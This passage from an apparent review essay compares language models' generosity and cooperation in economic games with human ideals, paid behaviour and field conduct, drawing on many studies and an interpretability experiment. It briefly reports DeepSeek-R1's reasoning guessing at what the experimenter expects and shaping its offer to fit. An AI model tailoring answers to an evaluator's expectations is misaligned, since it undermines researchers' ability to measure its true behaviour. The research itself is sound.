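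The correlation of 0.89 is less impressive next to the 0.78 for the Nash equilibrium, which contains no information about human psychology. People cooperate more when it earns them more points, so any player that responds to points will resemble them to some extent. Cera Palatsi and colleagues chose the step-by-step prompt and the logic check that produced the most cooperation in games where S was at least T, because cooperating was the only sensible choice there. People also cooperated most in those games, so the tuning, though intended to produce sound reasoning, probably improved the human match too.

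The match is also between group averages. Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues had sorted their players into five types, including "envious" players (30%), who cooperated only when it couldn't leave them behind the other player, and players who cooperated in every game (17%). Cera Palatsi and colleagues deliberately did not try to reproduce individuals. Only one of their three models, Llama, was a good match, and a researcher studying a new situation, with no human data to check against, would have had no way of knowing to pick it.

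The researchers had Llama play another 320 games that people had not played, with values of S and T up to 20. They registered the design of a human experiment in advance so that nobody could adjust the comparison afterwards. But the paper has no human results for these games, so its claim to predict cooperation is still untested.

### Repeated games

Two of the same models did much worse in a more recent experiment. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026), both at an American high school, had five small open models play the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds. People in an earlier study cooperated 56.1% of the time with the same partner and 28.5% of the time with changing partners. It makes sense to cooperate less with changing partners, because they can't reward you later.

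Most of the models cooperated more than people in both conditions, and none showed a drop close to the human one. Gemma 7B's cooperation fell from 93% to 88%, while Llama 3.1 8B and Phi Mini MoE cooperated more when they were told that partners would change. Qwen2.5 7B cooperated in every round, although in Cera Palatsi and colleagues' study it had played most like the selfish player of game theory. The two studies used different games and procedures. Gao and Raffo told the models to act as a human decision-maker and answer with one letter, and that one-letter format had made Llama's choices look random. They also seem to have run each condition only once, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

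*Playing repeated games with large language models*, by Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), found that GPT-4 erred in the opposite direction. GPT-4 played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. It never cooperated again after the first defection. When told in advance that the other player would defect only once, it defected in all ten rounds. A selfish player who knows when the game will end should also defect throughout, so GPT-4 may have been playing well.

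GPT-4 had more trouble with a game in which two players earn points only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. People often settle this by taking turns. Against a program that took turns, GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option and so matched the program only half the time. But when Akata and colleagues also asked it to predict the program's next choice, it predicted the alternation correctly from the fifth round onwards.

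The best support for the view in these experiments comes from how GPT-4 responded when Akata and colleagues changed the instructions. It began to forgive when told that other players sometimes make mistakes, a hint that has the same effect on people. It also coordinated better when asked to predict the other player's choice before making its own. With this second prompt, people who played against GPT-4 were more likely to believe they were playing a person. So GPT-4 had some knowledge of human conduct that it didn't use by default. But the researchers knew which behaviour they were looking for when they chose the hints.

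### Could the models be remembering?

Most of the human experiments in this debate have been published, so a model might match people only because its training text included the results. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raise this objection in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. A model that has memorized how people played a famous game does, in a sense, reproduce their conduct, but this gives us little reason to trust it in situations nobody has studied, where a simulation would be most useful.

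Cera Palatsi and colleagues saw signs of memorisation in their own work. Words such as "opponent" and "cooperate" led the models to use textbook scenarios instead of working through the points, so the researchers removed those words. They give two reasons to doubt that memorisation explains their results. First, nobody had played the 320 new games, so the models can't have memorised the answers. That is true, but without human results for those games, there is no match with human behaviour to explain. Second, they argue that the three models would have behaved more alike if they were all retrieving the same published data. That counts against simple copying, although one model may have memorised a paper that another had not.

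Researchers can also change an experiment so that the published answer no longer fits. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) did this with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an authority figure told participants to give another person what seemed to be painful electric shocks. Few people would say they'd obey, but 65% of participants did, so the experiment separates professed morality from conduct unusually well. Because the experiment is extremely famous, Aher and colleagues wrote an alternative scenario about sleepiness and driving. According to Cera Palatsi and colleagues' summary, text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, tended to obey as people did, at a rate of 75%.

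Horton and colleagues report a similar example from outside morality. In an experiment by the economist Ryan Oprea, people misjudged the value of gambles, then made much the same mistakes with sums that involved no risk. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek mostly gave the correct values, but made the same mistakes as people when told that they were "very bad at math". Oprea's experiment only became widely known in 2024, and Horton and colleagues found no published research that would have taught the models to connect poor maths with this pattern of errors. They conclude that the models probably learned the connection from ordinary examples of people making decisions.

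Their dictator games suggest that memory alone doesn't make models match people. Charness and Rabin's results were almost certainly in the training data of all four models, yet the models chose differently from people until the researchers gave them personas. This weakens the objection about memory, but also the view that models reproduce conduct, at least when they make their own choices.

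## The view that models match neither

Models from different companies often divide money differently, even though developers train them on much of the same web text. Given identical instructions, one model gives a stranger half the money and another gives nothing. This suggests that the text they have in common doesn't determine how a model divides money. Some researchers conclude that a model's choices mostly reflect how its developer trained it and how the experimenter worded the question, and copy neither human ideals nor human conduct.

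The argument starts from what developers reward in training. Suppose one company's raters favour warm, accommodating replies, while another company trains its model at length on mathematics problems with a single right answer. Asked to divide $10, the first model may give away $7 to be accommodating. The second may treat the request as another problem to solve and give nothing, which is the textbook solution for a player who only wants money. Neither model needs to have learned its answer from people like Anna. Since neither can spend the money, a hint in the prompt about the expected answer may be enough to change the choice.

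A cautious version of this view is that no single human standard describes all models, while a bolder version is that human standards explain little about even one model. If the bolder version is right, a model's answers should change a lot in response to details that barely affect people's answers and that no moral rule covers.

### The same instructions for villagers and models

The closest comparison with paid human players uses the high-stakes experiment in Indian villages. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) found that people become less willing to reject unfair offers when rejection costs them a lot. The effect is hard to study because proposers seldom make very low offers, so the researchers encouraged such offers in the instructions. They explained how a purely selfish responder would behave, and that a proposer who expects this should offer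 the minimum.

The encouragement seems to have worked. Proposers offered 24% of 20 rupees on average, 17% of 200, 14% of 2,000 and 12% of 20,000, compared with about 40% in ordinary ultimatum games. (The last figure is rough, because only 24 of the 458 proposers had 20,000 rupees to divide.)

Polachek and colleagues gave their ten models these instructions, and a version for the dictator game, between February 2025 and January 2026. Starting wealth was either nothing or 493 rupees, the average that some of the villagers had earned beforehand. People had faced four of the five stakes, but not the highest, 200,000 rupees. The first two columns of figures below are averages over those four stakes. The last column is a regression estimate, in percentage points, of how much ultimatum offers changed when the prompt ended with an extra reminder to respond as a human.

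| | Gave as dictator | Offered in the ultimatum game | Effect of the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in India | not tested | 19% | not tested |
| GPT-5.1 | 31% | 45% | +0.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 38% | +0.5 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 37% | −6.7 |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 34% | +5.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 28% | −2.5 |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 23% | +15.0 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4% | 20% | +20.7 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 37% | 6% | +30.3 |
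| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | +7.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8% | 2% | +3.4 |

(The technical identifiers that the researchers list are those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, not GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, so the exact versions of those two models are uncertain.)

In the ultimatum game, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o offered more than people at every stake people had faced. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro always offered less, and the other four offered more at some stakes and less at others. The average offer across the ten models is 24%, not far from the human 19%, but hardly any of the models are near the human figure. Pooling them would therefore hide how much most of them differ from people.

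The models' behavior across the two games is harder to explain as a copy of anything human. People typically offer more when the other player can refuse, but only five of the ten models did. GPT-4 gave away 49% when nobody could refuse and offered 23% when a refusal would have left it with nothing. Polachek and colleagues take this as a failure to understand the strategic difference between the games. GPT-4 could also have been following the instructions, since those for the ultimatum game contain a longer argument for a low offer, and a model that follows advice might follow a longer argument more closely. Either way, GPT-4 wasn't doing what people do, and it is hard to think of a moral ideal by which people should offer less to someone who can refuse.

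Some of the shifts look arbitrary. As dictator, Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half of the stake in all 300 replies at each of 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees, but exactly a fifth in all 300 replies at 2,000 rupees. People in the Indian experiment offered about five percentage points less for each tenfold increase in the stake, whereas no model's average offer fell by much more than two. Existing wealth had no significant effect on the villagers' offers, but GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 offered about 15 points less when told they already had 493 rupees, and most of the other models also offered less. Under a rule of fairness, a richer person might have to give more, but surely not less.

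The reminder's effect is surprising because every prompt already began by telling the model to respond as if it were human. Repeating this instruction at the end raised Kimi K1.5's offers by 30 points and Opus 4.1's by 21, and lowered Sonnet 4.5's by 7, to exactly 30% every time. Because every prompt included the opening instruction, Polachek and colleagues never measured what the models choose when they aren't asked to act as people.

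But the direction of these shifts supports the view that models know how people behave. I read the regressions as showing that, with the reminder, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K1.5 and Opus 4.1 each offered between 35% and 40% on average. That is about twice what the Indian proposers offered, but close to the average in ordinary experiments. The models seem to have moved towards typical human offers rather than towards the offers of people who had just read that they should offer the minimum.

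DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, shows how both kinds of knowledge can compete. In two published examples, its reasoning includes the facts that real proposers often offer 30% to 40% and that people often reject offers below 20%. It then returns to the advice in the instructions, and at one point includes a guess about the experimenter's expectations ("Maybe the answer expected here is 1"). Both examples end with an offer of 5 rupees out of 20, but DeepSeek-R1's most common offer was 1 rupee. Written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to what produced an answer, but these passages are hard to reconcile with the idea that the model simply doesn't know how people behave.

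### Selfish, human-like and altruistic offers

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, used much shorter prompts with no advice about what a sensible player should do. They asked six models to divide sums from $10 to $10,000 in an ultimatum game. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the responder was either a human or another AI. They repeated each combination at least 50 times. Apart from GPT-5 mini, the models were small enough to run on a laptop, so the results may be weak evidence about the flagship models of late 2026.

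They sort the offers into three patterns: selfish (as little as possible), human-like (near half) and altruistic (well over half). GPT-5 mini was the most selfish, with an average offer of 7.5%. Gemma 3 27B offered 23%, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 33%, Llama 3.3 70B 44%, Mistral 7B 62% and Llama 3.2 3B 68%.

These averages don't show that the same model could follow different patterns. According to Araujo and Uhlig's regressions, Llama 3.3 70B offered another AI over 90% of $10 when it played for itself, but recommended offering under 10% when it advised a person playing against an AI. Gemma 3 27B advised people playing against an AI to offer almost nothing out of $10 but about 86% of $10,000. Neither pattern matches a human ideal or the way people behave.

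Most of the models also treated human and AI responders differently. Averaged over the other conditions, the DeepSeek model offered humans 27 percentage points more than AIs, while Gemma offered them 24 points less. For most models, these differences were consistent across repetitions. We can often predict an offer well from the model, the stake and the players, but the rule differs from model to model, which is roughly what we'd expect if each developer's training had shaped its model differently.

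The models' written reasons for their altruistic offers mostly concern the danger of rejection. In one example, Mistral 7B called it rational to keep $1 and offer the other $9, to make acceptance more likely. Araujo and Uhlig suggest that post-training explains the altruistic offers, which look like the strongest evidence that it makes models too kind. But in the abstract of a later revision, they conclude that such offers "actually reflect acceptance risk". If so, a very generous ultimatum offer can come from bad strategy and needn't express a moral ideal.

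Fear of rejection can't explain everything, though, because several of Einwiller and colleagues' models gave away more than half even in the dictator game.

GPT-5 mini's results show that stinginess can also be a bad strategy. Araujo and Uhlig assumed that a human responder accepts any offer of at least 25%, so a proposer can keep at most 75%. A proposer who offers half keeps 50% and loses a third of the possible earnings, while one who offers 10% loses everything. GPT-5 mini, playing for itself against humans, lost about 60% of its possible earnings because many of its offers were too low. It came closest to the selfish player of game theory, but its offers did not account for how real people respond to selfishness.

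### Personas and partners

A defender of the view that models reproduce conduct could object that these prompts never specify which human the model should be. Ma (2026) tested this in *Can Machines Think Like Humans* by giving models detailed identities. GPT-4o and nine open models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3 families each played 10,000 dictator games. For each game, a program randomly drew a persona's traits, including age, sex, education, income and personality type. It also varied whether the other player was a friend or a stranger, and whether the dictator could take money as well as give it.

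Ma then checked whether each of 14 factors changed giving in the same direction as in experiments on people. GPT-4o matched people on only two, giving more to strangers it would meet afterwards and less when taking was possible. Its persona made no detectable difference, even across about 9,600 usable games. Ma suggests that efforts to remove stereotypes from GPT-4o may have caused this, in which case the developer's choices would have erased a pattern found in human behaviour.

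The largest Llama model, Llama 3.1 405B, did much better, matching people on ten of the 12 factors that could be compared. Ma reports ten out of 14, but studies of people disagree about household income, and people have no temperature setting. A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model that Ma added as a check also matched ten. These results are better than the paper's pessimistic conclusion implies. However, a match required only an effect in the right direction, and a model could give more when playing a highly educated woman and less when playing a poorly educated man just by following stereotypes.

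The amounts the models gave resembled human giving less than the directions did. Most of their gifts were nothing or half. People also favour these amounts, but in Engel's data about 42% of dictators gave something other than nothing, half or everything. The models' many gifts of nothing also fit poorly with the view that models repeat what people profess, because people rate giving nothing worst. Two of the small models made so many arithmetic mistakes that Ma could use fewer than 8% of their games, so their failure to match people is very weak evidence.

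In an older experiment, published in 2023, Johnson and Obradovich varied the recipient instead of the giver. The most generous of the early OpenAI models they tested shared money with other AI agents at rates similar to those between people, but shared substantially less with the human experimenter or an anonymous charity. A preference for software over charity has no obvious source in human morality. It also doesn't seem to be a lasting feature of language models, since the models tested are now old and most of those in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment were more generous to humans than to AIs. If anything, the reversal supports the claim that such preferences vary with the model and the prompt.

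### Changing generosity from the inside

In all of these experiments, researchers inferred a model's motives from its answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked instead at what happens inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, while it plays the dictator game. They first compared prompts that differed by one word. The model gave an average of 49.1% when the prompt called it "a generous decision maker", 22.1% when the prompt called it "a selfish decision maker", and 46.4% with no such description.

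A language model processes a prompt through a series of layers, 32 in this case. The state of each layer is a long list of numbers, written as a vector **h**. Individual numbers rarely mean anything on their own, so Zhang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite **h** as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Each feature has a fixed direction **d** and a strength that depends on the prompt, and many features correspond to recognisable ideas, such as equal division.

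They then looked for features connected with generosity. For each layer, they subtracted the state under the selfish prompt from the state under the generous one:

**δ** = **h**(generous) − **h**(selfish)

A feature's score was the dot product **δ** · **d**, which is large when the feature points the same way as the difference between the two states. The researchers kept features whose scores had the same sign across nine pairs of prompts, which varied in wording and sums of money. From these, they selected the 2,048 with the largest average scores, or 0.024% of all features.

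A feature might accompany generosity without causing it, so the researchers changed the features directly. They ran the generous prompt but replaced the strengths of selected features with those recorded under the selfish prompt. Changing 328 features that were relatively active during multi-step reasoning problems reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points. Changing 327 features associated with quicker judgments, such as whether a film review is positive, reduced it by 1.0 point, and changing a similar number of randomly chosen features from the rest of the set reduced it by 0.6 points.

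Finally, they combined the differences in feature strength into a single vector **v** for each layer and added it to the model's state while it read a neutral prompt:

**h**′ = **h** + α**v**

Positive values of α moved giving towards an even split, and negative values moved it towards zero. The same vectors worked in games that the researchers hadn't used to find them. In the trust game, the model normally invested 16.4% of its money, but it invested 43.2% with α at 1 and 2.8% with α at −1. The vectors barely changed its answers to three arithmetic trick questions, which suggests they didn't simply make it produce larger or smaller numbers.

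The experiment suggests that a model's generosity can be adjusted without giving it new knowledge about people, since its weights stayed the same throughout. The unaltered model was also inconsistent by human standards. As a dictator it gave slightly more than people in Kovacs and colleagues' six-country sample, but as an investor it sent far less than the half that people typically send.

Zhang and colleagues studied only a post-trained model, so their results don't show whether its generosity came from the original text, from the raters or from both. Both the word "generous" and the positive vectors moved the model towards giving half, the split that people rate most appropriate. This favours the view that models repeat what people profess, since a model with no trace of that norm might have given away $80 or $90 out of $100.

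### A shared lean

Variation between models doesn't refute the claim that they lean towards approved answers. We can write the share that a model gives in response to a prompt as

giving = μ + *a* + *b*

where μ is a tendency common to all models, *a* is the effect of a particular developer's training, and *b* is the effect of the prompt. The view that models match neither standard is right to say that *a* and *b* are large. But μ could still be close to the choice that people approve of, just as a town can have a typical house price even though some houses cost ten times as much as others.

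Some evidence supports such a lean. Zhang and colleagues describe the 46.4% that Llama gave under a neutral prompt as close to the results of several earlier experiments on other models. Most of the models in Einwiller and colleagues' study also centred on half. Three of the four newest models that Polachek and colleagues tested offered more than people did at every stake that people faced, even though the instructions told them to offer the minimum. Polachek and colleagues suspect that generous models fall back on socially desirable answers learned from text in which fairness is prominent.

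The same experiment also shows how weak the evidence is. The ten models' average ultimatum offers have a mean of about 24% and a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. If we treat them as a random sample of models, the standard error of the mean is 15/√10, or nearly 5 points, which is about the size of the gap between the models and people. So these figures can't establish that models in general are kinder than people who read the same instructions. (The models aren't a random sample, and four of them come from OpenAI, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.)

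A defender of the lean also has to say what would count against it. No result could refute it if gifts of half are taken to show the lean, gifts of 90% an excess of it, and gifts of nothing the influence of the prompt. In a fair test, researchers would fix a set of neutral prompts in advance, collect people's ratings and paid choices for the same game, and check whether the models' answers are closer to the ratings or the choices. They would also include models from many developers, and their base models where possible.

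On current evidence, the cautious version of the view looks right. No single human standard describes how all of these models choose, and a result for one model under one prompt is a poor guide to another. The bolder version goes too far, because equal splits appear too often under neutral prompts to be an accident of one company's training. Average giving alone can't show how much of the models' other behavior resembles that of humans. The table shows where the three views' predictions differ.

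| | Models repeat what people profess | Models reproduce what people do | Models match neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average giving | Near the choice people rate most appropriate, which is usually half | Near the average among people who play the same game for money | Depends on the developer and the wording, and may fall well above or below both human standards |
| Spread of choices | Narrow, with few choices that people condemn | As wide as among people, including some who keep everything | Often narrow for one model and prompt, but wide across models and prompts |
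| Predictions of others | Too kind if the model expects people to live up to their ideals, but accurate if it keeps ideals and conduct apart | Accurate, and similar to the model's own choices | May be accurate or not, with no stable relation to the model's own choices |
| Base against post-trained models | Both lean towards approved choices if the text is the cause, but only post-trained models do if raters are | Base models come closest to human conduct, and post-training may pull them away from it | Post-training changes choices a great deal, in a direction that depends on what the developer rewarded |

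## Which human data to compare with: imagined, paid or everyday choices

The dictator-game players in Engel's collection and in Kovacs and colleagues' six-country sample gave quite different amounts, but both groups largely played for money. A researcher could also compare a model with people who only imagined having the money, or with people who unexpectedly received money and didn't know that anyone was studying them. The same model could seem much more generous than one of these groups and hardly more generous than another.

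People who only imagine the choice are in one respect the closest match to a model, because neither receives any money. If these people also say they would give nearly half, then much of what looks like unusual kindness in models is shared by people when giving costs them nothing.

### Dictator games with and without pay

Economists usually pay participants according to what they decide. They worry that when generosity costs nothing, people will give the answer that makes them look good, or won't think very hard. Many psychologists leave the payment out and trust volunteers to answer honestly.

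Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, had people play the dictator and ultimatum games with and without pay. When players earned money, the two games produced significantly different results, so fairness alone couldn't explain how people divided it. Doubling the sum didn't change this. The paid results replicated, but the unpaid ultimatum results did not. A researcher who compares a model with one group of unpaid proposers may therefore reach a conclusion that wouldn't hold for a second group.

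Amir, Rand and Gal (2012), in *Economic Games on the Internet*, recruited 756 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small sums. Everyone received 40 cents for taking part. In half of the groups, players could earn up to another dollar from the points they scored in a game. In the rest, points were worth nothing. Only people who correctly answered questions about the rules and payment could play. Dictators gave 43.8% on average when points were worth nothing and 33.2% when they were worth money, so a one-dollar stake reduced giving by about a quarter.

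A later and larger experiment did not find this effect. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, asked 1,195 people in the United Kingdom to divide £1. They told some participants that the payment was certain, others that one person in ten would be paid, and the rest that the payment was hypothetical. All three groups gave about 42%. But when the researchers raised the sum to £5, with 308 new participants, those certain of payment gave 31.4%, while the hypothetical group gave 41.1% and the one-in-ten group gave 42.4%.

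Brañas-Garza and colleagues think that £1 was too little for people to care about. That can't be the full explanation, because a dollar did matter to Amir and colleagues' participants, who came from a different website and played nine years earlier. The result for the one-in-ten group is more surprising, and it makes it less clear what should count as "paid" data. Each dictator's decision in Kovacs and colleagues' sample also had only some chance of counting. If people treat a modest chance of payment much like no payment, that could partly explain why those dictators were so generous.

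Averages may hide the effect of payment. In *Economic and hypothetical dictator game experiments*, Ben-Ner, Kramer and Levy (2008) found that real and hypothetical gifts were "remarkably similar" on average, but that personality helped explain which people's real and hypothetical gifts differed. They concluded that extraverts were "all talk", while agreeable people were "for real". A model could therefore match both averages and still be wrong about which people give what they say they would.

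Bühren and Kundt (2015), in *Imagine being a nice guy*, gave 150 students in Hamburg three choices. In each, the student could take 50 cents and give another student the same, or choose an alternative:

- 50 cents for herself and nothing for the other student
- 50 cents for herself and €1 for the other student
- €1 for herself and nothing for the other student

The first alternative hurts the other student for no gain, the second helps the other student at no cost, and the third is selfish. Of the 70 students who imagined the money, 15 chose the equal split every time, compared with two of the 80 who played for real money. Only one student who imagined the money always chose the worst outcome for the other person, compared with eight who were paid. We calculate from the published categories that about a third of the students who imagined the money gave up 50 cents to share equally, compared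 with a fifth of those who were paid.

However, paid students were also somewhat more willing to let the other person end up with more than themselves, though the difference was not statistically significant. Payment seems to have weakened their attachment to equality more than their goodwill. A model that always splits equally, even when an unequal split would do more good, therefore resembles people who are imagining the choice.

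Studies of dictator games also disagree about whether gifts vary more or less when no money is at stake. Brañas-Garza and colleagues found that hypothetical gifts bunched more tightly around half than paid ones did, but Amir and colleagues found that unpaid gifts were more spread out. So we can't assume that a narrow range of answers from a model is typical of imagined choices.

### What people think "hypothetical" means

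Calling a choice "hypothetical" may not convince participants that nobody will be paid. Brañas-Garza and colleagues ran a third experiment in which 299 people divided £5 that nobody would receive. Before choosing, participants estimated the chance that someone would get real money. The researchers used three kinds of instructions, each copying a style found in published studies.

| Instructions | Average estimated chance of real payment | Average gift out of £5 |
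|---|---|---|
| Payments are hypothetical | 30% | £1.64 |
| Imagine dividing the money | 40% | £1.82 |
| The money is not real | 10% | £2.03 |

Fewer than 30% of participants who read that payments were hypothetical were sure that no money would change hands. About 10% of those told to imagine the decision were sure of this. Almost everyone passed an attention check at the end, so careless reading probably doesn't explain the confusion.

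People gave most when the instructions made it clearest that the money wasn't real, which is what we'd expect if people are more generous when giving costs them nothing. But only the difference between the first and last rows was statistically significant. The 18 people who were certain that the money was real gave less on average than the others, but 18 is too few for this to mean much.

The first row also fits poorly with the £5 experiment, which used the word "hypothetical" too. Participants in that experiment gave 41.1%, whereas £1.64 is 32.8%, although the two experiments ran on the same website within two weeks of each other. One possible reason is that asking people about payment made them think about it. Whatever the reason, the "imagined" figure is uncertain by several percentage points.

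### Splitting a model's excess generosity

Suppose that a model gives 50%, that people give *h* when they imagine the choice and that people give *p* when they are paid. The model's excess over paid conduct is 50 − *p*, which we can split into two parts:

50 − *p* = (50 − *h*) + (*h* − *p*)

The first part is how much more the model gives than people who, like the model, have no money at stake. The second is how much more people give in imagined choices than in paid ones. In the £5 experiment, *h* is 41.1 and *p* is 31.4, so the first part is 8.9 percentage points and the second is 9.7, for a total excess of 18.6. Slightly more than half of the model's excess therefore also appears in people when they only imagine the choice.

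The table repeats the calculation for the other results. The first column of figures is *h* and the second is *p*.

| Experiment | Imagined or unpaid | Paid | Model over imagined | Imagined over paid | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, £5 | 41.1% | 31.4% | 8.9 | 9.7 | 18.6 |
| Dictator game, $1 | 43.8% | 33.2% | 6.2 | 10.6 | 16.8 |
| Dictator game, £1 | about 42% | about 42% | about 8 | about 0 | about 8 |
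| Ultimatum game, $1 | 46.1% | 49.7% | 3.9 | −3.6 | 0.3 |

The model is about 8 points more generous than paid people in the £1 game, and payment explains none of that gap. The gap more than doubles if we use the £5 game instead, although the model's behaviour is the same. If we then replace the £5 game's imagined figure with the 32.8% from the later experiment, payment explains only 1.4 points of the gap, and the other 17.2 are due to the model.

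The split is arithmetic and doesn't explain why the model gives half. A model that gave exactly *h* might have learned how people talk about imaginary money, or might have reached that number for another reason. But the split does clarify what a researcher means by "this model is kinder than people". The claim could be that the model is kinder than people who answer the same question on the same terms, or only that it gives up no real money by being kind.

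Professed morality also depends on whether people are asked what is appropriate or what they would do. In the imagined choices, they rate an even split as most appropriate but say they would give a little less on average. A model that always gives half therefore follows the ideal more closely than people say they would.

### Games in which generosity can pay

The gap between imagined and paid choices is reversed in the last row of the table, where Amir and colleagues' paid proposers offered slightly more than unpaid ones in the ultimatum game. The difference was on the edge of statistical significance, and the researchers concluded that stakes have little effect on offers. A small rise would make sense, though, because a low offer is riskier when a refusal costs real money. In this game, a model that offers half is almost exactly as generous as paid people.

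Payment had no significant effect in their trust game either. Taking paid and unpaid players together, investors sent 56.6% and trustees returned 40.1%. The same was true of a public goods game, in which four players each decided how much of 40 units to put in a shared pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and divided it equally, so each unit returned only half a unit to the player who put it in. A selfish player would contribute nothing, but people contributed 67.7% on average. (Each group had only about 95 people, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.)

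The public goods game has the same conflict between private and joint gain as the prisoner's dilemma. This suggests that using unpaid human data might not do much to close the gap in cooperation that Brookins and DeBacker found between GPT-3.5 and people. But some evidence suggests that money does matter in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap*, Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2016) had 479 residents of suburban Tokyo and 162 students play it for several stakes. People cooperated more at the lower stakes, whatever the absolute amounts were. They seem to have compared the stakes and cooperated when it cost them less. A model given one stake per conversation can't make that comparison, so it is better compared with people who faced a single stake.

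### When somebody gets hurt

The gap between words and actions can be much larger when a decision involves physical harm. In *What we say and what we do* (2012), FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues gave 20 people a real £20 note each and told them that another participant was about to receive 20 electric shocks. The people given the money had already met this other participant, who was an actor, and had felt a mild shock themselves. They could spend up to £1 per shock to weaken or cancel it. At the end, they could press a button that multiplied their remaining money by a random factor of up to ten, for a possible £200. They watched what seemed to be a live video of the shocks, but it was a recording of real shocks that the actor had received earlier.

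Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said what they would do. On average, they said they would keep £1.53, and only 7% said they would keep any money. People in the real experiment kept £12.52 on average, and all of them kept some.

The researchers had also described both versions to 88 people and asked them to predict the difference. Three-quarters expected participants to keep less money when the shocks were real. So people exaggerated their own kindness when they imagined the choice, and they were also wrong about how others behave. A model that learned from what people write about each other could pick up the same mistake.

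A second set of experiments suggests that the difference between imagined and real choices came from how detailed the imagined situation was, rather than from real money. FeldmanHall and colleagues created three more imaginary versions, each more detailed than the last. One was a longer written description, and another had people go through all 20 decisions on a computer. In the most realistic version, people met the other participant, felt the sample shock and made the same 20 decisions, but knew that both the money and the shocks were imaginary. People kept more money as the versions became more realistic, and in the most realistic one they kept about as much as people had in the real experiment.

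This matters for language models because most prompts resemble the short description. A model that says it would spend the full £20 is giving the usual human answer to that kind of question. The next step is to write a much fuller prompt, with 20 separate decisions and a running total of the money, and see whether the model's answers shift as people's did. If they don't, the model has learned what people say about such choices but not how their answers change with the situation. However, the groups were small, and the short description asked for one decision while the real experiment asked for 20. Someone who would refuse to trade another person's safety for money in a single decision might still save a few pence on each shock.

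Real choices are not always more selfish than imagined ones. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) adapted the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless somebody diverts it towards one. In the experiment, 192 students in Belgium faced two cages connected to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter explained that the machine would give the five mice a very painful shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to shock the single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock. Another 83 students from the same pool read about the situation and said whether they would press the button.

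ScienceAlert reports that 84% of the students who faced real mice pressed the button to harm one mouse and spare five, while 66% of those who imagined the dilemma said they would. The students had nothing to gain either way. It is hard to call either choice more moral, since philosophers disagree about this case. But a model that refused to press the button would match the choice of 34% of the people who imagined the dilemma and only 16% of those who faced it.

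Bostyn and colleagues also gave the students in the real version ten imaginary dilemmas a week or two beforehand. Their answers did not predict whether they pressed the button. In a published comment, Plunkett (2019) criticized parts of the study but agreed that research on hypothetical judgments can't replace research on real decisions. A student who suspects that a university wouldn't really hurt the mice isn't facing the dilemma, which is a difficulty for any such experiment.

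A later study used people instead of mice, with shocks that were painful but minor. In *Beyond Hypotheticals*, an early version of the paper, 438 participants had to choose between letting two people receive a shock and giving it to a third. According to the revised version, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, answers to traditional imaginary dilemmas moderately predicted what participants did. About a third changed their decision when they faced the same choice again, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. A model that answers a scenario only once, in a fresh conversation, can't balance one decision against another in this way.

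### Outside the laboratory

Paid experiments measure conduct, but conduct of an unusual kind. The participants know that a researcher will look at what they do, and the instructions often offer them little to do except share or refuse to share. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, argue that such conditions make people seem kinder than they are in ordinary markets. They write the value of an action *a* as

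U = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

where W is the value of the money it brings, M is its moral value to the person, v is the size of the stakes, n is the social norm and s is the degree of scrutiny. Unlike Krupka and Weber's formula, this one includes the effect of being watched. If scrutiny is high in the laboratory and low elsewhere, the same person can be generous in one place and selfish in the other without any change in her values.

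In *Natural-field dictator game shows no altruistic giving*, Winking and Mizer (2013) tested whether people share a windfall when they don't know they are in an experiment. At bus stops in Las Vegas, a stranger who claimed to be in a hurry gave people some casino chips while a second stranger stood nearby. Nobody shared the chips with the second stranger, even when the first had suggested that they could. Many other people did share when they knew they were taking part in an experiment.

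With the bus stop result included, a model that gives half exceeds everyday conduct by 50 percentage points. Using the £5 experiment for the other figures, the model gives 8.9 points more than people do in imagined choices. People give 9.7 points more in imagined choices than in paid ones, and 31.4 points more in paid choices than at the bus stop. This last gap is the largest, and it has nothing to do with language models. It comes from combining very different experiments, so it is best read as an illustration.

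But a bus stop in Las Vegas isn't a neutral sample of everyday life either. Few people think they owe a stranger half of a lucky gift, and those who keep all of it may still tip waiters, give to charity or help a neighbour move house. People are also often under scrutiny in everyday life. Levitt and List's argument implies only that the laboratory figure may not carry over, not that people are always less generous outside the laboratory.

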